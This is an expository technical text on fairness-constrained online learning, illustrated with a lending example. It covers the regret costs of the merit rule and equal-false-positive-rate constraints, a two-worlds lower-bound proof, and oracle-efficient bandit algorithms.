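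With k groups spread evenly over a fixed range, neighbouring groups are about 1/k apart. Telling them apart takes about k² observations of each, or about k³ rounds in total, since the groups share the rounds equally. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can avoid this. Ignoring constants, ten groups require something like 1,000 rounds of choosing almost at random, compared with about ten for a learner without the fairness rule. With two groups the difference is small.

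Detailed application forms can make matters far worse. Joseph and colleagues describe a borrower who repays only if several conditions all hold, such as a college degree, a clean driving history and no earlier default. The lender doesn't know which conditions matter. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features and each applicant has exactly ten of them, which allows 184,756 combinations. However many applicants have defaulted, the next one might have the ten features that repayment requires, so the lender may stay unsure for an enormous number of rounds. A learner that only has to be right most of the time can start by assuming that all 20 features are required, and drop the ones a borrower lacks whenever that borrower repays. If it learns every outcome, it makes at most 20 mistakes. The merit rule causes much less regret when rewards are a linear function of the features, but the lender has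 to know that they are linear.

A follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), drops the requirement of one applicant per group and one choice per round, so a company can hire any number from any group. It keeps the principle that the algorithm gives nobody preference until the evidence is conclusive.

The merit rule and equal false positive rates are different requirements, and neither implies the other. Hedden's coin predictions satisfy the merit rule, although their false positive rates differ between the two rooms. A lender that sets different cut-offs for different groups to equalise false positive rates would break the merit rule.

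### Two recent prices

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, give sharper figures for how much rules about individuals increase regret. They study a platform that chooses which creator's video to show each viewer. They apply the merit rule to the creators and require it to hold in every round for every viewer who could arrive. With linear rewards, the rule raises the best achievable regret from order log T to order log² T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is an increase from about 14 to about 191.

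The extra logarithm comes from near ties. After t rounds, an ordinary learner can confuse two creators whose rewards differ by about 1/√t. The creators are that close for about a 1/√t share of viewers, and each mistake loses at most about 1/√t, so the loss in round t is about 1/t. These losses add up to log T. A fair learner has to be nearly certain before it prefers anyone, so it treats creators as tied when their rewards differ by up to about √(log T / t). This raises the loss in round t to (log T)/t and the sum to log² T. The calculation assumes that near ties are rare, and the theorem also assumes that each creator is clearly the best for some share of viewers.

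Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, use a rule that fits lending better, since it protects the person the decision is about. People with similar features must have similar chances:

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where p(x) is the chance of approval for someone with features x. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If L is 5 and two applicants differ by 0.02 on a single score between 0 and 1, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The lender can't jump from refusal to approval at a cut-off and has to raise the chance gradually.

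Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is of order √T with up to three features. With d ≥ 4 features, regret also includes a larger term, of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)). For a million applicants, √T is 1,000, while the new term is 10,000 with four features and about 215,000 with ten. This term arises because the best shape for the gradual rise depends on how applicants are spread along the whole boundary between approval and refusal, and with more features there is more boundary to learn.

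That regret is measured against the best policy that obeys the same rule, so it leaves out the permanent loss from obeying the rule. Xue and colleagues calculate that loss separately, and for large L it is of order 1/L² per round. Zhang and Wang don't need to calculate such a loss, because the best unconstrained policy already satisfies the merit rule.

Xue and colleagues' algorithms also satisfy their constraint exactly in every round, because the Lipschitz condition depends only on the policy and can be checked before the first applicant arrives. The false positive rate depends on who would default as well, so a learner that has to equalise it needs some room for error.

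### Two tolerances

Bechavod and colleagues provide that room by using two tolerances. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policies must have a rate gap of at most γ′ in every round. The learner's regret is measured against the best policy whose gap is at most a smaller tolerance, γ.

The difference γ′ − γ is the slack. If γ is 5 points and γ′ is 10, a lender that estimates a policy's gap at 5 points, give or take 4, can deploy the policy because the true gap is at most 9. Without slack, the lender would have to be certain that the gap is at most 5, which data can never quite establish. The next section shows that regret then generally grows in proportion to T.

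The size of the slack affects what the regret figure means. The best mixture of the earlier Rules A and B has an error rate of 22% at a tolerance of 5 points and 21% at 10 points. If a learner is allowed up to 10 points but is compared with the best policy at 5, it could make 100 fewer errors than that policy over 10,000 applicants, and so have negative regret, simply because the policy has to meet a stricter standard.

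If a regulator caps the gap at 5 points, then 5 is γ′, and the lender's regret is measured against the best policy at some lower tolerance, say 3 points. The best mixture with a 3-point gap uses Rule A 40% of the time and has an error rate of 22.4%. A lender that matches it has zero regret, but over 10,000 applicants it makes about 40 more errors than the best policy the regulator allows.

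## Why an unknown distribution makes the constraint costly

Slack lets a lender deploy a policy whose gap it knows only roughly, but the lender still has to deploy something while its estimates are poor. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this waiting period has a minimum price. Their theorem takes a horizon T and an exponent α between 0 and 1/2. The learner must keep its rate gap at or below T^(−α) in every round, except with probability δ, and its rival is the best policy whose gap is exactly zero. There is a set of only four classifiers for which every such learner, however clever, has an expected regret of at least order T^(2α). (T must be at least 16^(1/α), and δ at most 0.24.)

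Since the rival has a gap of zero, the learner's tolerance equals its slack, γ. With γ = T^(−α), T^(2α) is 1/γ², so halving the slack quadruples the minimum regret. For a million applicants, ignoring constants, the theorem gives these figures.

| α | Largest gap the learner may have | Regret of at least order |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3.2 points | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 1 point | 10,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 points | 63,000 |
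| close to 1/2 | 0.1 points | 1,000,000 |

A regret of 1,000 is √T, which an online learner generally has to expect even without the constraint, so the constraint does not worsen the growth rate when the allowed gap is 3.2 points. It does for smaller gaps, and at a tenth of a point the theorem rules out learning. The algorithms in the next section reach these rates, up to logarithmic factors.

### Two worlds

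The proof uses two populations, or worlds, that a lender can hardly tell apart but that need different rules. Applicants come from groups F and M, and each submits one of four kinds of form, x₁ to x₄. All eight combinations of group and form are equally likely. With γ = 0.05, these are the numbers of applicants who would repay out of every 100 of each kind.

| Form | Group F, both worlds | Group M, world 1 | Group M, world 2 |
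|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| x₂ | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| x₃ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a general γ, the 70 and 30 become repayment rates of (1 + 8γ)/2 and (1 − 8γ)/2. The worlds differ only in group M, where x₁ and x₂ swap repayment rates.

The lender has four classifiers. It can approve everyone, refuse everyone, or use one of two sensible rules, h₁ and h₂. Both rules approve x₁ and x₃ in group F. In group M, h₁ approves x₁ and x₃, and h₂ approves x₂ and x₃.

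Among 800 applicants in world 1, 100 of each kind, rule h₁ makes 60 errors in group F, where it approves 30 defaulters with form x₁ and refuses 30 repayers with form x₂. It makes 140 errors in group M, where it relies on the wrong form, so its overall error rate is 200 in 800, or 25%. Each group contains 200 people who would default. Rule h₁ approves 30 of them in F and 70 in M, so its false positive rates are 15% and 35%. Rule h₂ makes 60 errors in each group and approves 30 defaulters in each.

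| Classifier | Error rate, world 1 | Gap, world 1 | Error rate, world 2 | Gap, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 25% | 20 points | 15% | 0 |
| h₂ | 15% | 0 | 25% | 20 points |
| Approve everyone | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The wrong rule errs 0.25 of the time and has a gap of 4γ, while the right rule errs 0.25 − 2γ of the time and has a gap of zero. The most accurate rule in each world is therefore also exactly fair, so a lender who knew which world it was in could satisfy the constraint without losing accuracy. Any loss the constraint causes here comes from the lender not knowing which world it is in.

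### A quarter of the weight each

The lender may mix classifiers, and the gap of a mixture is the weighted average of the gaps of its parts. In world 1 only h₁ has a gap, so a mixture that gives h₁ weight w has a gap of 4γw. The gap stays within γ only if w is at most 1/4. The same limit applies to h₂ in world 2.

A lender who can't tell which world it is in has to satisfy both limits at once. It can put at most a quarter of the weight on each of h₁ and h₂, which leaves at least half for the constant classifiers, and these are wrong half the time. With γ = 0.05, the best such mixture has an error rate of ¼ × 25% + ¼ × 15% + ½ × 50% = 35% in either world. The right rule has an error rate of 15%, so the lender makes 20 extra errors per 100 applicants until it can tell which world it is in.

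The factor of four is a convenient choice. If the wrong rule's gap were only twice the tolerance, the lender could put half the weight on each rule and would not need the constant classifiers. Any factor above two forces some weight onto them, but a much larger factor would make the worlds easy to tell apart. The damaging differences between groups are therefore those a few times larger than the tolerance, because the constraint permits smaller ones and larger ones soon show up in the data.

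### How long the ignorance lasts

The standard measure of how easily data separate two populations is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each applicant, take the logarithm of how much more probable that applicant's form, group and label are in world 1 than in world 2, and average this over applicants drawn from world 1. Only members of group M with form x₁ or x₂ contribute, and they make up a quarter of all applicants. Each of them contributes 8γ ln((1 + 8γ)/(1 − 8γ)) on average, so the divergence per applicant is

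D = 2γ ln((1 + 8γ)/(1 − 8γ)),

which is close to 32γ² when γ is small. Divergences add up over independent applicants, so after t applicants the total is tD. Pinsker's inequality then limits what anyone can do with the data: the probability of any event, including "the lender uses h₁ in this round", differs between the worlds by at most √(tD/2).

With γ = 0.01, the forms that matter have repayment rates of 54% and 46%, and D is 0.0032. After 10 applicants, the probability of any given behaviour by the lender differs by at most 13 percentage points between the two worlds. After 100 applicants, the limit is 40 points.

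A rough estimate of the waiting time treats each labelled applicant from group M with form x₁ or x₂ as a vote on which world the lender is in. Each vote is right with probability (1 + 8γ)/2, and the majority among about 0.085/γ² votes is right 99% of the time. Only one applicant in four provides a vote, so the lender needs about 0.34/γ² applicants. The table assumes that the lender uses the best safe mixture until then. For comparison, the last column gives the extra errors of a lender with no fairness constraint that happens to use the wrong rule throughout the wait.

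| γ | Divergence per applicant | Applicants until 99% sure | Extra errors, constrained | Extra errors, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0847 | 135 | 27 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.00321 | 3,400 | 470 | 68 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000320 | 340,000 | 43,000 | 680 |

When γ shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001, the divergence falls by a factor of 100 and the wait grows by the same factor, because the error of an estimate from n samples shrinks as 1/√n.

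The last two columns matter more for the fairness question. Both lenders go equally long without knowing the distribution. During that time the unconstrained lender's losses are only of order 1/γ, because the wrong rule's error rate is just 2γ higher than the right one's. The constrained lender can't use a nearly perfect rule that might be unfair, so it falls back on one that is wrong half the time, and its losses are of order 1/γ².

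### Completing the proof

The waiting-time calculation describes one particular lender. The theorem has to cover every learner, including one that guesses or shifts its weights gradually.

With δ = 0.01, the learner's policy in world 1 must satisfy the constraint with probability at least 99%, and when it does, h₁ has at most a quarter of the weight. So the chance that the learner uses h₁ in any given round of world 1 is at most 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The same bound holds for h₂ in world 2. In rounds so early that no event's probability can differ by more than 0.01 between the worlds, the chance of using h₁ in world 2 is at most 0.27. In each of those rounds, the learner in world 2 therefore uses h₁ or h₂ with probability at most 0.53 and a constant classifier with probability at least 0.47. By the same argument, these bounds also hold in world 1.

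Each use of a constant classifier raises the expected errors by at least 0.25 compared with the right rule, so regret grows by at least 0.47 × 0.25, or about 0.12, in each early round. By Pinsker's inequality, the early rounds last at least until t = 2 × 0.01²/D. Since D is at most 64γ² when γ is at most 1/16, this gives

K = 0.01²/(32γ²)

rounds. Regret of 0.12 per round for K rounds is of order 1/γ², which is T^(2α).

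### Ignorance of the groups, not hidden labels

The bound of order 1/γ² does not depend on one-sided feedback. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to a learner that sees the form, group and label of every applicant up to round t, including whether refused applicants would have repaid. A learner that sees labels only for the people it approves has less information, so it can do no better.

Hidden labels make only a modest difference in these worlds. Suppose the cautious lender puts half its weight on the constant classifier that approves everyone. It then approves three-quarters of the group M applicants with form x₁ or x₂, half through the constant classifier and another quarter through whichever rule favours their form. It sees three-quarters of the useful labels, so the wait grows by a third, from 3,400 applicants to about 4,500 when γ is 0.01. If it put that half of its weight on refusing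 everyone instead, it would make just as many errors and learn much more slowly.

Hidden labels can mislead a learner that estimates false positive rates from its own records, but the learner can fix this by approving people. Its initial ignorance of the groups is a separate problem that it can overcome only by waiting, and the constraint forces it to use a poor policy in the meantime.

### No slack at all

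In the same worlds, suppose the learner's tolerance is zero, so it may not use h₁ at all in world 1, however small the wrong rule's gap is. With a million applicants, choose repayment rates of 50.01% and 49.99%, which give the wrong rule a gap of one-hundredth of a percentage point. Over all million rounds, the probability of any behaviour by the learner differs between the worlds by at most about 0.1. With δ = 0.01, the learner uses a constant classifier at least 88% of the time and makes at least 0.22 extra errors per applicant, or 220,000 in total. A longer horizon doesn't help, because there is always a pair of worlds with a gap too small to detect by the end, so regret grows in proportion to T.

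Bechavod and colleagues remark more broadly that a learner held to any tolerance cannot in general achieve useful regret against the best policy at that same tolerance. That looks too pessimistic for a fixed tolerance above zero. Suppose the learner and the best policy both have tolerance γ, say 5 points. Replacing that policy with "approve everyone" for a share s/γ of decisions reduces its gap by s and raises its error rate by at most s/γ. The learner can therefore aim at the best policy with a gap of γ − s and keep s as slack. Their upper bound gives regret of about 1/s² + √T for learning with slack s, and aiming for the smaller gap adds at most Ts/γ. With the best choice of s, the total is of order (T/γ)^(2/3). This is large, but for a fixed γ it grows more slowly than T. It rises back to order T as γ approaches 1/√T, in agreement with the two worlds.

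### A scaling law with a tiny constant

The theorem describes how regret scales, but its constant is far too small to predict how much regret to expect. K, the number of rounds the proof covers, is 0.03 when γ is 0.01 and about 3 when γ is 0.001. It is below 1 unless γ is under about 0.0018. For a million applicants and α = 1/4, the regret the proof guarantees is less than a thousandth of one error.

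Part of this comes from slack in the proof. The figure of 0.01 for the largest difference between the worlds is arbitrary. Raising it to 0.25 still leaves a constant classifier with at least 23% of the choices and covers many more rounds. With γ = 0.01, the 0.25 figure gives 39 rounds and at least two extra errors, compared with 470 for the simple lender in the table. The unavoidable number of extra errors for these worlds lies somewhere between, and the proof was meant only to establish how that number grows.

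The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing only that some set of classifiers and some population are this hard. The example has four classifiers and a population chosen to match the tolerance. The constraint will add less regret for a lender whose good rules have false positive rate gaps well inside the tolerance, or whose groups differ so much that 50 labels are enough to detect the difference. It may add almost none for a lender with ten years of records on similar applicants.

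The guarantee for the algorithms that match this example's rate assumes that the lender can also use two crude rules, "approve only group F" and "approve only group M". Bechavod and colleagues leave these out of their four classifiers, and the example no longer works if they are added. "Approve only group F" has a gap of −100 points, so giving it a small weight offsets a positive gap. With γ = 0.05, a lender can give it 5% of the weight and give 47.5% each to h₁ and h₂. The gap is then 47.5% × 20 − 5 = 4.5 points in both worlds, and the error rate is 21.5%, compared with 35% for the earlier mixture. For smaller γ, the excess error over the right rule shrinks in proportion to γ, and the regret from waiting drops to order 1/γ.

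The law holds again for a different pair of worlds. Suppose there is one good rule, which approves x₁ and x₃ in both groups, and its gap is +4γ in one world and −4γ in the other. Group F repays half the time on both x₁ and x₂. Group M repays at a rate of (1 − 16γ)/2 on x₁ and (1 + 16γ)/2 on x₂ in one world, and these rates are swapped in the other. Any weight on a group-only rule that reduces the gap in one world increases it in the other, so the lender can again put no more than a quarter of the weight on the good rule until it knows the sign of the gap. A lender that knew the sign could cancel the gap by putting a weight of about 4γ on the right group-only rule. The divergence is still of order γ², so the minimum regret is still of order 1/γ².

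### Other limits that bind in every round

The same arithmetic applies to constraints that have nothing to do with groups. A doctor wants the drug that best relieves a symptom, subject to a limit on side effects. A company wants notifications that keep people using its app without leading too many of them to turn notifications off. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study learners that must keep an expected cost below a threshold in every round without knowing the rewards or costs of most actions. The learner starts with one action that it knows is safe, and the safety gap is the difference between that action's cost and the threshold.

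They prove that the worst-case regret of any such learner is at least

(1 − r₀) / (21 × (safety gap)²),

where r₀ is the average reward of the safe action on a scale from 0 to 1. The form is again an inverse square. A constant classifier plays the part of the safe action in lending, with a rate gap of zero and, in the two worlds, an accuracy of 1/2. Its safety gap is therefore the tolerance γ, and the formula would give 0.024/γ², or about 240 errors when γ is 0.01. Their theorem is about rewards and costs that are linear in the features of an action, so this is an analogy and not a bound for the lender. Still, its constant is large enough to mean something, and it falls within a factor of two or so of the 470 in the table above. The regret becomes linear once the safety gap shrinks to about 1/√T, the same point at which learning stops in the theorem for false positive rates. Whether the square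 in their lower bound is the best possible is an open question.

When there is no slack, so that the learner and its rival face the same threshold, their upper bound on regret is still only of order √T divided by the safety gap. In their simulations, where the safe action had a cost of zero, regret rose as the threshold fell from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2.

How freely a learner can explore depends on whether the limit applies to each action or to the average over its random choices. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if every action must be safe, a gambler with separate slot machines can't explore, because the gambler learns nothing about the other machines by playing the safe one and might break the limit by trying another. If the limit applies to the average, the gambler can try an unknown machine with a small probability and play the safe one otherwise. Equal false positive rates are a limit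 on the average, which is why the lender in the two worlds can give h₁ a quarter of the weight before knowing whether it is fair. Unlike the gambler, the lender also learns about its other options by playing safe, because approving everyone shows how any rule would have treated the same applicants.

Some constraints add little regret. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) require every action to earn at least a fixed fraction, say 90%, of what an established baseline would earn. A clinic might insist that no patient gets a treatment much worse than the current one. Over T rounds, the paper's learner uses the baseline, with a little random variation added, only about log T times, compared with up to order √T for an earlier method. The learner's total regret is about √T. The constraint and the goal both depend on reward, so a nearly optimal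 action comfortably meets the constraint, and everything the learner finds out about rewards also helps it identify safe actions. A constraint adds much more regret when a nearly optimal option can violate it, as in the two worlds, where h₁ is almost as accurate as h₂ but has four times the permitted gap.

### When the feedback never shows the constrained quantity

Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, study counterfactual fairness, a constraint that is harder to observe. An action is fair if a person's expected reward differs by no more than a set tolerance from what it would be if a protected attribute, such as sex, had been different. The learner chooses one of several actions for each arrival and sees the reward, but it never sees the reward in the counterfactual case and has to infer it from a model that both cases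 share.

Unlike Bechavod and colleagues, they let the learner violate the constraint and measure its performance by a joint loss, which is the regret against the best fair action plus the total amount by which the chosen actions exceed the tolerance. They prove that the joint loss is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case, and give algorithms that match this bound up to logarithmic factors.

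The proof again compares two possible worlds, this time with three actions. The first has a high reward but is fair in only one of the worlds. The second is fair in both and earns slightly less, by ε. Neither reveals which world the learner is in. The third is fair and informative but earns much less. The learner needs about 1/ε² uses of the third action to find out which world it is in, and each use loses a constant amount of reward. A learner that never finds out loses about ε per round, or εT over T rounds. The worst ε for the learner makes these two losses equal, which happens at ε = T^(−1/3), where both are T^(2/3). For a million rounds, ε is 0.01 and the loss is about 10,000 either way.

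The lender's problem leads to the same exponent if one adds up its excess gaps as well as its regret. A slack of T^(−α) in every round allows a total excess of up to T^(1−α), while regret is T^(2α). With a million applicants and α = 1/4, regret is of order 1,000 but the excess gaps can add up to about 32,000. At α = 1/3 both are of order 10,000, and any other α makes one of them larger. Adding the two treats one percentage point of excess gap in one round as equal to a hundredth of an error, which is a value judgement. A lender that cares mostly about errors would choose α = 1/4.

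The exploration period in Huh and colleagues' guarantee contains a factor of 1024^(2/3), or about 100. For a run of 10,000 rounds, the guarantee would require about 47,000 rounds of exploration, even with the problem's other difficulty factors set to 1. Their experiments omit this factor. In those experiments, some rival methods had negative regret because they chose unfair actions with high rewards, while the methods that explored first broke the constraint less.

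They also show that, for some problems, no amount of exploration is enough. Their example has one kind of person, two actions and two possible worlds. Both worlds produce the same observable rewards, but in one of them, one action would have treated the person differently had the protected attribute changed. Every learner has a joint loss of at least T/8 in one of the worlds, because no data it could collect would distinguish them. Learning is possible if the observed cases, pooled over all actions, vary in every direction that the model uses to fill in the counterfactual cases.

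Equal false positive rates pass this test as long as the lender may approve anyone, because approving everyone for a while reveals the missing labels. If the lender can never approve certain kinds of applicants, and those applicants are more common in one group, it cannot determine the gap between the groups' false positive rates, however long it waits.

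## Algorithms that keep the constraint while they learn

A lender that approves everyone sees every label, but no lender can do that for long. Once it refuses people again, it can't see which refusals are mistakes, and most learning algorithms need to know their own losses. Bechavod and colleagues get around this by changing how the lender counts losses, then describe three algorithms that keep the constraint in every round.

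### Counting losses without the missing labels

The ordinary count adds 1 for an error and nothing for a correct decision. The changed count adds 1 for every refusal, right or wrong, and 2 for a bad approval.

| Decision and true label | Ordinary loss | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 0 | 0 |
| Approved, would default | 1 | 2 |
| Refused, would repay | 1 | 1 |
| Refused, would default | 0 | 1 |

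The lender can now calculate its loss in every round. A refusal has a loss of 1 whether or not the applicant would have repaid, and an approval has a loss of 0 if the borrower repays and 2 if they default. Compared with the original loss, this adds exactly 1 for each applicant who would default, whether the lender approves or refuses them. The lender's decisions don't affect how many such people apply, so the change raises every policy's total loss by the same amount.

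In the earlier example, 600 of the 2,000 applicants would default. Rule A makes 400 errors. It approves 150 defaulters and refuses 700 people, so its changed loss is 2 × 150 + 700 = 1,000. Rule B makes 480 errors, approves 130 defaulters and refuses 820 people, so its changed loss is 1,080. Rule A is lower by 80 in both errors and changed loss, and regret depends only on such differences.

The change turns the lender's problem into a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees some features, picks an action and learns the loss of only that action. Good algorithms for this already exist, but they usually assume losses between 0 and 1. The lender therefore halves the changed losses before running the algorithm, and its regret is then twice the algorithm's.

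One-sided feedback doesn't by itself make regret grow faster. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a standard classification of problems with incomplete feedback by the order of their best achievable regret: trivial (1), easy (√T), hard (T^(2/3)) and hopeless (T). Apple tasting is in the easy class.

The new table doesn't help with the fairness constraint, because false positive rates still depend on the missing labels. All three algorithms therefore start by approving everyone.

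### Approve everyone, then commit

The simplest algorithm approves the first N applicants. Among the policies with a small enough gap in false positive rates, it then picks the one that makes the fewest errors on those applicants' labels and uses it from then on. The first N rounds can't break the constraint because approving everyone makes the gap zero.

Each opening round adds at most 1 to the regret. Afterwards, the chosen policy's error rate is roughly 1/√N higher than that of the best fair policy, which adds up to about T/√N over the remaining rounds. The total is about

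N + T/√N.

The regret is the same sum as for the two slot machines, so the best N is again about T^(2/3) and the regret is of the same order. The lender's estimates of the false positive rates are also off by about 1/√N, so the slack is about T^(−1/3). For a million applicants, ignoring constants, this means approving 10,000 people, with a regret of about 20,000 and a slack of one percentage point.

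Bechavod and colleagues call this regret sub-optimal, but that is true only for some amounts of slack. Suppose the lender wants a slack of T^(−α) and so approves the first T^(2α) applicants. Its regret is then about T^(2α) + T^(1−α). If α is at least ⅓, the regret is of order T^(2α), which matches the lower bound from the two worlds. If α is below ⅓, the second term is larger, and the lender does better to approve the first T^(2/3) applicants instead. Its regret is then of order T^(2/3), with less slack than it was willing to accept.

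A better algorithm can therefore improve the growth rate only if the lender accepts a slack larger than T^(−1/3). The largest possible improvement is at α = ¼. For a million applicants, the slack is then about 3 points and the lower bound is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

### A weight for every fair mixture

To get that improvement, the learner has to keep learning after the opening rounds. One way is EXP4, a bandit algorithm that keeps a weight on every policy in a list. In each round it adds up the weights of the policies that would approve the applicant. If they make up 70% of the total, it approves with probability 0.7. Suppose it approves and the borrower defaults, a loss of 1 on the halved scale. The algorithm divides the loss by 0.7, to make up for the times when it would have refused and learned nothing about approving, and shrinks the weight of every policy that would have approved. Over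 many rounds the weight moves to the policies with the smallest losses.

The list must be finite, and every policy on it must pass a fairness test on the labels from the opening rounds. Some best fair policy mixes at most two classifiers, so the list needs only mixtures of pairs. With 1,000 classifiers there are 499,500 pairs, and varying the mixing weight in steps of 0.1 percentage points gives about 500 million mixtures. Rounding to the nearest step adds at most about 1,000 errors over a million applicants. The list's length has little effect on regret, which grows with the square root of the length's logarithm, and the natural logarithm of 500 million is about 20.

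This method has regret of order T^(2α) for a slack of T^(−α), which matches the lower bound for any α between ¼ and ½. But even with only 1,000 classifiers, it has to update 500 million weights for every applicant. If a form has 40 yes-or-no features and each classifier approves the people who have all the features on some list, there are about a trillion classifiers and 6 × 10²³ pairs, far too many for any computer to store.

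### Letting a training program do the search

Ordinary training programs find good classifiers in sets of that size without listing every one. Theorists call such a program an oracle, and an algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each use of the program counts as one step. The definition counts steps this way because finding the classifier with the fewest errors can be very hard in the worst case, even in simple sets. The main result of Bechavod and colleagues is an oracle-efficient algorithm that matches the regret of EXP4.

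It starts by approving everyone for about √(T ln(|H|/δ)) rounds, where |H| is the number of classifiers, ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the permitted chance of breaking the constraint. (Xue and colleagues also start with roughly √T rounds of exploration, though only to learn the rewards.)

The algorithm then measures rate gaps on the labels it has collected. It keeps every mixture of at most two classifiers whose measured gap is no more than γ + β, where γ is the tolerance for the policy it is compared with and β is an allowance for sampling error. Without the allowance, the best fair policy might fail the test by chance. But sampling error can also make a gap look smaller, so policies that pass may have true gaps up to γ + 2β. The algorithm does not update this test with labels from later rounds.

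### Solving the fair problem

To find good policies among those that pass, the algorithm builds a solver for fair cost-sensitive classification. Each past applicant has one loss for approval and another for refusal, and the solver looks for the mixture of policies with the lowest loss that passes the test. To use a standard training program, it labels each applicant with the decision that has the lower loss and weights them by the difference between the two losses. It then runs the two-player game of Agarwal and colleagues, in which one player picks classifiers and the other sets a penalty on the gap in false positive rates.

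Bechavod and colleagues change the game so that errors can be measured on one data set and gaps in false positive rates on another, whereas the original measures both on the same records. They do this because only the opening rounds have labels for everyone. They also add a calculation that reduces the game's final mixture, which can contain a great many classifiers, to just two.

The solver relies on having the rules "approve only group F" and "approve only group M". Suppose a mixture's gap is 8 points in M's direction and the tolerance is 5. Giving 3% of the weight to "approve only group F" reduces the gap to 0.97 × 8 − 3 ≈ 4.8 points and adds at most 3 points of error. Exceeding the tolerance therefore never reduces error by more points than the excess. A penalty of two points of error for each point of gap always outweighs that reduction, and with the penalty capped at 2, the game finishes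 after a predictable number of rounds.

### Learning among the policies that pass

For the remaining rounds, the algorithm uses a modified version of the bandit method for very large sets of policies from *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014). In each round it computes a probability distribution Q over the passing mixtures, draws a mixture from Q, and draws a classifier from that mixture.

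To compare policies it did not use, the algorithm uses the same correction as EXP4. If the lender approved someone with probability ¼, the resulting loss counts four times towards every policy that would have approved them and zero towards the others. On average this gives the right loss for every policy, but the estimate is noisy when the probabilities are small.

Let r(π) be the estimated regret of a policy π, meaning its estimated loss per applicant minus the lowest estimate among the passing policies. Let μ be the smallest chance that the algorithm allows any decision to have. Define

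b(π) = r(π) / (4(e − 2) μ ln T).

The distribution Q must then meet two conditions:

- Low regret: the average of b(π) over policies drawn from Q is at most 4.
- Low variance: for every passing policy π, the average over past applicants of 1/(chance that the lender decides as π would) is at most 4 + b(π).

The low-regret condition keeps most of the probability on policies that have done well. The low-variance condition makes the lender agree often enough with every promising policy to estimate its loss accurately, but allows rougher estimates for policies that already look bad. For example, with a million applicants and μ = 0.0025, the denominator of b is about 0.1. A policy whose estimated loss is 0.3 above the best then has b = 3, so its average inverse chance can be as high as 7, compared with a limit of 4 for the best-looking policy.

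To find Q, the algorithm starts with zero weight on every policy. If the weights violate the low-regret condition, it shrinks them all. Otherwise, it uses the solver to find the policy that most violates the low-variance condition and gives that policy more weight. Once both conditions hold, it puts any leftover probability on the best policy so far.

Finally, it replaces a small share 2μ of its decisions with coin tosses, so that both approval and refusal always have a chance of at least μ. No loss then counts more than 1/μ times. (Valdrighi and colleagues deal with the same weakness by pooling the records of every policy used during training.)

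If the test was sound, none of this can break the constraint, because mixing policies averages their gaps and a coin toss has a gap of zero. With μ = 0.1, the coin tosses reduce a gap of 8 points to 6.4.

### The guarantee

The theorem assumes that the set of classifiers contains four simple rules, which approve everyone, nobody, only group F and only group M. It also assumes that neither group's would-be defaulters are a vanishing share of all applicants, because the lender has to estimate a false positive rate from them. Apart from that, the population can be anything. With δ at most 1/√T, the algorithm keeps every policy's gap within γ + β with probability at least 1 − δ, where

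β is of order √(ln(|H|/δ)) / T^(1/4),

and its regret against the best policy with a gap of at most γ is of order √T × ln(|H|/δ), up to further logarithms. The limit on δ is there because the test may discard the best fair policy with probability δ, and the regret could then be as large as T.

A lender that wants less slack can approve everyone for longer. For any β, regret is of order

ln(|H|/δ)/β² + √T ln(|H|/δ).

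In powers of T, this is the trade-off of regret T^(2α) for slack T^(−α), with α between ¼ and ½.

Take a million applicants, 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.001. Then ln(|H|/δ) is 13.8, the lender approves everyone for about 3,700 rounds, and the slack is 0.12, or 12 percentage points, times a constant that the theorem doesn't state. To reduce the slack to 2 points, the second formula requires about 34,500 rounds. (By that formula, 1,000 rounds would be enough for a slack of 12 points. The theorem allows for more because the extra rounds don't change the growth rate.)

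The table puts the logarithms back into the simple method's regret, which becomes N + T√(ln(|H|/δ)/N), and sets all unstated constants to 1.

| Slack | Regret, adaptive algorithm | Regret, approve then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 points | 29,000 | 45,000 |
| 2 points | 48,000 | 55,000 |
| 1 point | 152,000 | 148,000 |

When the allowed slack is 10 points, the simple method still does best by approving 15,000 people first, so it ends up with a slack of 3 points. The adaptive algorithm has a third of the simple method's regret when the allowed slack is 10 points, and about the same regret when it is 1 or 2.

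### How mild is the cost?

Bechavod and colleagues call the constraint's effect on regret "mild", which is right for the growth rate. One-sided feedback already allows no better than √T, and the constraint leaves that rate unchanged if the slack may be of order T^(−1/4). By contrast, the merit rule of Joseph and colleagues can slow learning enormously. The opening rounds may also add few errors. In the example with Rules A and B, approving everyone makes 8 more errors per 100 applicants than the best policy with a 5-point gap, so 3,700 opening rounds add about 300 errors.

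The slack is less mild. Its unstated constant can be estimated for that example, where would-be defaulters from group M make up 20% of applicants and those from group F make up 10%. The 3,700 opening rounds provide about 740 defaulters from M and 370 from F. For a classifier that approves 20% of defaulters in each group, the measured gap has a standard error of 2.5 points. To be 99.9% sure about 1,000 classifiers at once, the lender has to allow for nearly five standard errors, or 12 points. Since the test doubles this allowance, the true gap could be up to 25 points above the tolerance.

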